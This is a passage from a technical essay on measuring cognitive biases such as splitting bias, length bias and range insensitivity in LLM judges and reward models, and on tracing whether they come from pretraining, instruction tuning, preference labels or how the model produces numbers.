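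They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias from five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Paired comparisons within each scenario would detect this kind of failure.

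A developer who corrects a splitting bias in a reward model should therefore train at least two different starting models against the corrected reward model, or have it pick the best of many answers from each. The developer should then measure the length, formatting and confidence of the resulting answers, as well as the number of headings. If developers use a judge only for evaluation, they don't train models against it, so training can't shift the bias to another feature. But a new prompt or further training of the judge could change how it responds to ranges, length or order, so the full set of tests is worth repeating after either change.

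## Telling inherited biases from new ones

Suppose the tests find that a judge gives safety more weight when it is divided into parts. Many people do the same, but that doesn't show the judge learned the bias from them. Any system that starts from equal weights and adjusts too little will have this bias, even if it was never trained on human judgments. Developers need to know where the bias came from, because better preference labels may do little to fix one that arose before the labels were collected.

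The bias has four plausible sources. A model may pick it up from human-written text during pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next word. Instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, may add the bias or bring it out. The people who label preferences for a reward model may have the bias themselves and pass it on through their labels. The bias may also arise when a model turns a judgment into a number, regardless of what the model learned from people.

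### People and models on the same materials

People and models can be compared directly by giving both the same descriptions. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a 2025 study of omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. On matched pairs of descriptions, models showed a stronger bias than people. We would expect models that merely copied the average human answer to be as biased as people, so something in training may have amplified the bias, though the study had only 13 pairs.

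Even close agreement can result from the format alone. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments could change when the cases were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about these judgments did not hold up. The controls for length and order therefore matter here too.

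A judge that reproduces the details of human biases is more likely to have learned them from people than one that matches only the average shift. For example, people adjust their weights to ranges much better with swing questions than with direct ones, and some people lower an objective's weight when it is split. A shared mechanism could still explain a match on these details.

Counting how often models give humanlike answers doesn't show where those answers come from. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring and framing but not splitting bias or range insensitivity. The researchers turned 220 scenarios into 27,500 prompts and collected over 2.8 million responses. The share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

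Some of those answers may have nothing to do with human bias. In one example question, people in a room start laughing, and the model has to label this as good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that answered at random would appear biased two-thirds of the time. A matching question without the element that triggers the bias would provide a baseline.

The survey also compares models with similar origins but different training. QwQ-32B, which Qwen's developers trained to reason, gave biased answers 20.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with DeepSeek's reasoning training had a rate of 26.2 per cent, no better than the 26.0 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. A tester has to compare a model with its own earlier version to find out what training changed.

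### A base model and its tuned version

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text instead of following instructions, so asking it for weights may produce nonsense. The tester can instead write a short record of a decision that ends with "The official chose Bus", then compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word. The same method works on the tuned version.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares how well base models and their post-trained versions predict what each person did, using transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Instruction tuning made the predictions worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training to reason by 0.14. The decline from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer base models predicted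 people better than older ones.

This suggests that tuning often weakens human patterns. But the effects are small and averaged over many kinds of behaviour, so a model could become less humanlike overall and still acquire a particular human bias. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of the Knobe effect, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. Models showed this bias particularly after tuning, and intervening on specific layers reduced it without further training.

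The kind of human data a model is trained on also matters. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that training on people's preferences between answers did not by itself make a model's responses more humanlike, and could make them less so, whereas training on answers people had written did. Similarly, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in experiments, predicted people's choices better than its base model did, even on new tasks. A model trained on records of people setting weights might therefore inherit a splitting bias that a model trained only on preferences between answers would not.

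### Swapping the instruction data

A bias that appears only after tuning may still come from pretraining, which may leave a tendency that has no visible effect until the model learns to answer questions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each base model on both datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base should have similar biases if pretraining determines them, while models with the same instruction data should if the data do.

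One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), while their original tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. After the swap, most of the models were still biased in the same direction as others with the same base. A base model that passes a splitting test may therefore still be the reason its tuned version fails.

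Across all the biases, models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

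However, the groups overlapped heavily, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text. The result supports the idea that the differences come mainly from the base model, but it doesn't show that they come from human text in particular. Some biases also went from near zero to much higher when only the random seed changed. A tester who trains one model per condition could mistake this variation for an effect of the data.

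### What reward models inherit

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it can inherit tendencies that its preference labels don't contain. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-token answer (a word or part of one) to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".

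When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The top ten answers for Gemma models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The difference reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models weren't just favouring familiar words.

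The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues used a score that treats one as if reward training had produced it from the other:

score = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

p and q are the probabilities that the two models give a word. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is 0.35. If it rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the ratio is far larger, but the score is only 0.0000035 because both models almost never use the word. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, "freedom" scored higher than "love" from Gemma to Llama. The gap generally grew with model size, so using a larger base model may not remove an inherited bias.

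The ten reward models also differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed, and stopped changing about a third of the way through training. In other runs, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from a different dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and largely offsetting it took roughly 100,000 preferences.

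Even that wasn't always enough, since reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 preferences. Other researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on more than 630,000 preferences, and a large gap remained between them. However, their method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its values too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found another inherited preference, with reward models slightly favouring text from their own base model's family even after the researchers accounted for the preference data.

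To test for splitting bias with the same design, a tester can train reward models from several bases on the same labels and measure the shift in safety's weight at regular intervals. If the shift differs between bases early on and the difference shrinks as training continues, the base models probably caused the difference. However, this design detects only differences between bases, so it would miss a splitting bias that Llama and Gemma had both learned from similar web text. To detect a shared bias, the tester needs labels known to be free of it.

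### Labels from simulated raters

Existing labels give only a rough idea of what a reward model could have learned from them. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data behind the four reward models they tested. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, the labels favoured it 65.5 per cent of the time. The models favoured structured answers much more often, at 89.5 per cent. Training may have amplified the preference, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because structured answers in the training data may also have been better in other ways.

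Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained reward models with extra examples in which the version with the exaggerated feature was labeled as worse. This cut the average gap between models' and people's preferences for such features from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The improvement doesn't show what caused the bias, though, because new labels can offset a bias that came from the base model.

Simulated raters avoid this uncertainty because the tester decides how biased they are. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, turned test questions on 29 cognitive biases into pairs of answers, one biased and one unbiased. They labelled the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train the language model Mistral-7B.

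Before this training, Mistral gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, the figure was 47.9 per cent. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, it fell to 1.8 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why a three-quarters majority had such a large effect. A reward model that fits the labels exactly scores the biased answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a preference of 75 per cent. But training a language model to maximize that score pushes it towards giving the biased answer every time.

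Horter and colleagues reduced the damage by having another model estimate whether each preferred answer reflected a bias, then giving suspicious labels less weight. With the same three-to-one labels, the share of unbiased answers rose to 67.6 per cent. The method worked only for biases that the other model could recognise. The improvement exceeded 80 percentage points where that model identified the biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time, but was at most 1 point where its accuracy was below 55 per cent. Splitting bias would be especially hard to recognise, because it shows only when someone compares choices under two descriptions, and a single choice of the safer bus could reflect a sincere preference for safety.

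They did not plant a splitting or range bias, but the equal-weight anchor makes it easy to plant one of known size. An unbiased simulated rater would use the true weights from the earlier splitting example, which put Bus B ahead by 0.02. If the log-odds of a choice are 20 times the lead, this rater picks Bus A 40 per cent of the time, whether safety is whole or split into two parts. A rater whose weights are halfway between the true weights and equal weights picks Bus A 18 per cent of the time when safety is whole and 69 per cent when it is split.

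The tester trains one reward model on each rater's labels, using the same base model and prompts. Splitting safety raises the biased rater's weight on it by 0.083. Suppose the weight rises by 0.10 in the reward model trained on that rater's labels, and by 0.03 in the one trained on unbiased labels. Then 0.03 of the 0.10 rise doesn't come from the biased labels, and the other 0.07 does, which is 84 per cent of the bias planted in the rater. Adding raters with smaller and larger biases would show whether reward models always inherit the same share of the bias.

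In the range experiment, the tester can have the simulated raters give a fixed price difference less influence as the price range widens. Every prompt must state the range. In both experiments, the tester should train the reward model on some kinds of decision, such as buses, and test it on others, such as boilers. Otherwise the model might learn only that Bus A tends to win when the word "braking" appears.

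Simulated labels show how training transmits a bias, but not whether the people who label real data have one. To find out, the tester has to give those people both descriptions of the same decisions.

### Probabilities of parts and wholes

The closest evidence on how models treat parts and wholes comes from probability judgments. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

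P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Describing an event by its parts can increase its support. Suppose "the bus breaks down" has a support of 2 and "it doesn't" has a support of 8, so the probability of a breakdown is 20 per cent. If engine failure, a flat tyre and an electrical fault each have a support of 1, listing them raises the support for a breakdown to 3 and its probability to 27 per cent. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), the original explanation was that listing the parts draws attention to them. This is much like the salience account of splitting bias.

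Weights differ from probabilities in three ways. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events must always add up to the probability that one of them happens, whereas the weights of parts add up to the weight of the whole only in the additive model with fixed end points. A weight also depends on a range, which a probability doesn't have. Finally, a forecast can be compared with how often events happen, but no outcome can show that safety deserved a weight of 0.40.

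In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two systems on 160 texts, each with exactly one of three possible labels. One was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, whose probabilities they read from its first token, "yes" or "no". They asked about each label separately, so the three probabilities should have added up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, which fits support theory's prediction for people, while Qwen's added up to 0.71.

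The proposed explanation for Jev is simpler than support theory. Jev tends to agree too readily with statements that a particular label applies. Exactly one of the three labels is correct, so their probabilities should average 0.333, but Jev's averaged 0.380. The excess of 0.047 is counted three times when the three probabilities are added, which brings the total to 1.14 instead of 1. It is counted only once when the probabilities of a statement and its negation are added, and that total was 1.05.

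Another result is evidence against the human explanation. Support theory predicts that people will judge "the label is A or B" more probable than "the label is not C", because the first statement names the possibilities. Li and colleagues found the reverse in both systems, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen. Jev therefore matched only one of the two predictions about people. The study used only one wording for each kind of statement, so some of the difference may come from the phrasing.

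A pull towards the middle of the scale could also produce totals above 1. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found humanlike errors in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They compared these errors with a model of human judgment in which a person draws N mental samples of an event and combines them with a prior of strength b centred on one half. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

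(Nθ + b) / (N + 2b)

With N = 10 and b = 1, the answers for an event and its opposite add up to 1, but the answers for three exclusive events add up to 13/12, or 1.08. This excess doesn't require extra attention to the parts. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that next-word training leads models to make a similar calculation. If so, the models' errors would resemble human errors without being copied from them. They didn't test this by changing the training.

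This account fits Jev only partly. A pull strong enough to produce a total of 1.14 would lower the average probability of "A or B" from 0.667 to about 0.62, as Li and colleagues observed. It would also lower the average for "not C" by the same amount, but Jev's average for those statements was 0.674.

### Merging options in one list

A splitting test usually presents all the objectives in one list, whereas Li and colleagues asked about each label separately. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) came closer to the list format in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, by merging answer options in multiple-choice questions about images. The models had to divide a total probability of 1 among the options. On average, the smallest model gave a merged option 11.5 percentage points less than its parts had received separately, and the largest model gave it 5.4 points less.

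In one example, the model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98 when the alternatives were "bottom right" and "center". After the researchers merged the first two options into "upper left or bottom right", the merged option got only 0.31. An equal-weight anchor can't explain this, because even a model that only counted options would give each of the two remaining options 0.50.

Further training on correct answers raised the smallest model's accuracy but left a shortfall of 12.3 points. Noh and colleagues then trained it on regrouped versions of each question, setting the target for a merged option to the sum of the targets for its parts. This reduced the average discrepancy between the original and regrouped answers from 14.8 to 5.8 points. A developer could try the same approach on splitting bias by training a judge to give the same verdict on whole and divided descriptions. As with other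 repairs, reducing the bias this way wouldn't show where it came from.

### How a model produces its numbers

The best way to isolate the effect of producing a number is to keep the model and question the same and change how the tester obtains the answer. Li and colleagues also asked Qwen to write out its probabilities. For single labels, these averaged about 0.342, so three would add up to roughly 1.03 instead of 0.71. For a statement and its negation, the total rose from 0.74 to 1.05. The model erred in opposite directions depending on how the researchers read its answers, so a single fixed bias can't fully explain the results.

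Written numbers have their own biases. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' stated probabilities cluster near the ends of the scale. In Li and colleagues' data, 0.05 and 0.95 made up 70 per cent of the written answers.

A judge's habits with numbers can create a splitting effect by themselves. Suppose a judge wants to give safety 20 points and everything else 80, but uses only multiples of 10 and never gives an item zero. If safety is split into four equal parts, each should get 5 points but gets 10. Safety then has 40 points out of 120, so its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Allowing decimals, or asking for points out of 1,000, should remove this effect. The tester should also look for the bias in choices, where the judge doesn't have to produce a number.

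A tester can also measure these habits without asking the judge to make a decision. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had 19 models assign percentages to expressions of probability, then compared the totals for opposite expressions, which should be 100, with a human benchmark. If a judge fails this check in the same direction as its splitting effect, the tester has more reason to suspect that the effect comes from how the judge assigns numbers.

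More than one source can contribute to a bias, so it is worth running several of these comparisons on the same judge:

| Result | Likely origin | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| People and the judge show the same shift on identical descriptions | Unknown | Human text, labels or a shared mechanism could explain it |
| The base model and its tuned version show the same shift | Pretraining or architecture | The bias may not come from human text |
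| Only tuned models show the shift, and it follows the instruction data after a swap | Instruction data | Random seeds can produce similar differences |
| Only tuned models show the shift, and it follows the base model after a swap | A tendency in the base model that tuning brings out | The base models may differ in architecture as well as text |
| Reward models with the same labels differ by base, and more labels narrow the gap | The base model | A bias common to all the bases would not appear |
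| The shift grows with the bias planted in simulated labels | Preference labels can transmit the bias | Real raters may not have it |
| The shift remains after training on unbiased simulated labels | The base model or the training method | More unbiased labels might still remove it |
| The shift appears in stated points but not in choices, or reverses when the answer format changes | Number production | Stated weights and choices may also differ for other reasons |
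| The shift is similar in stated points and in choices | Probably not number production | Further comparisons must separate the other sources |
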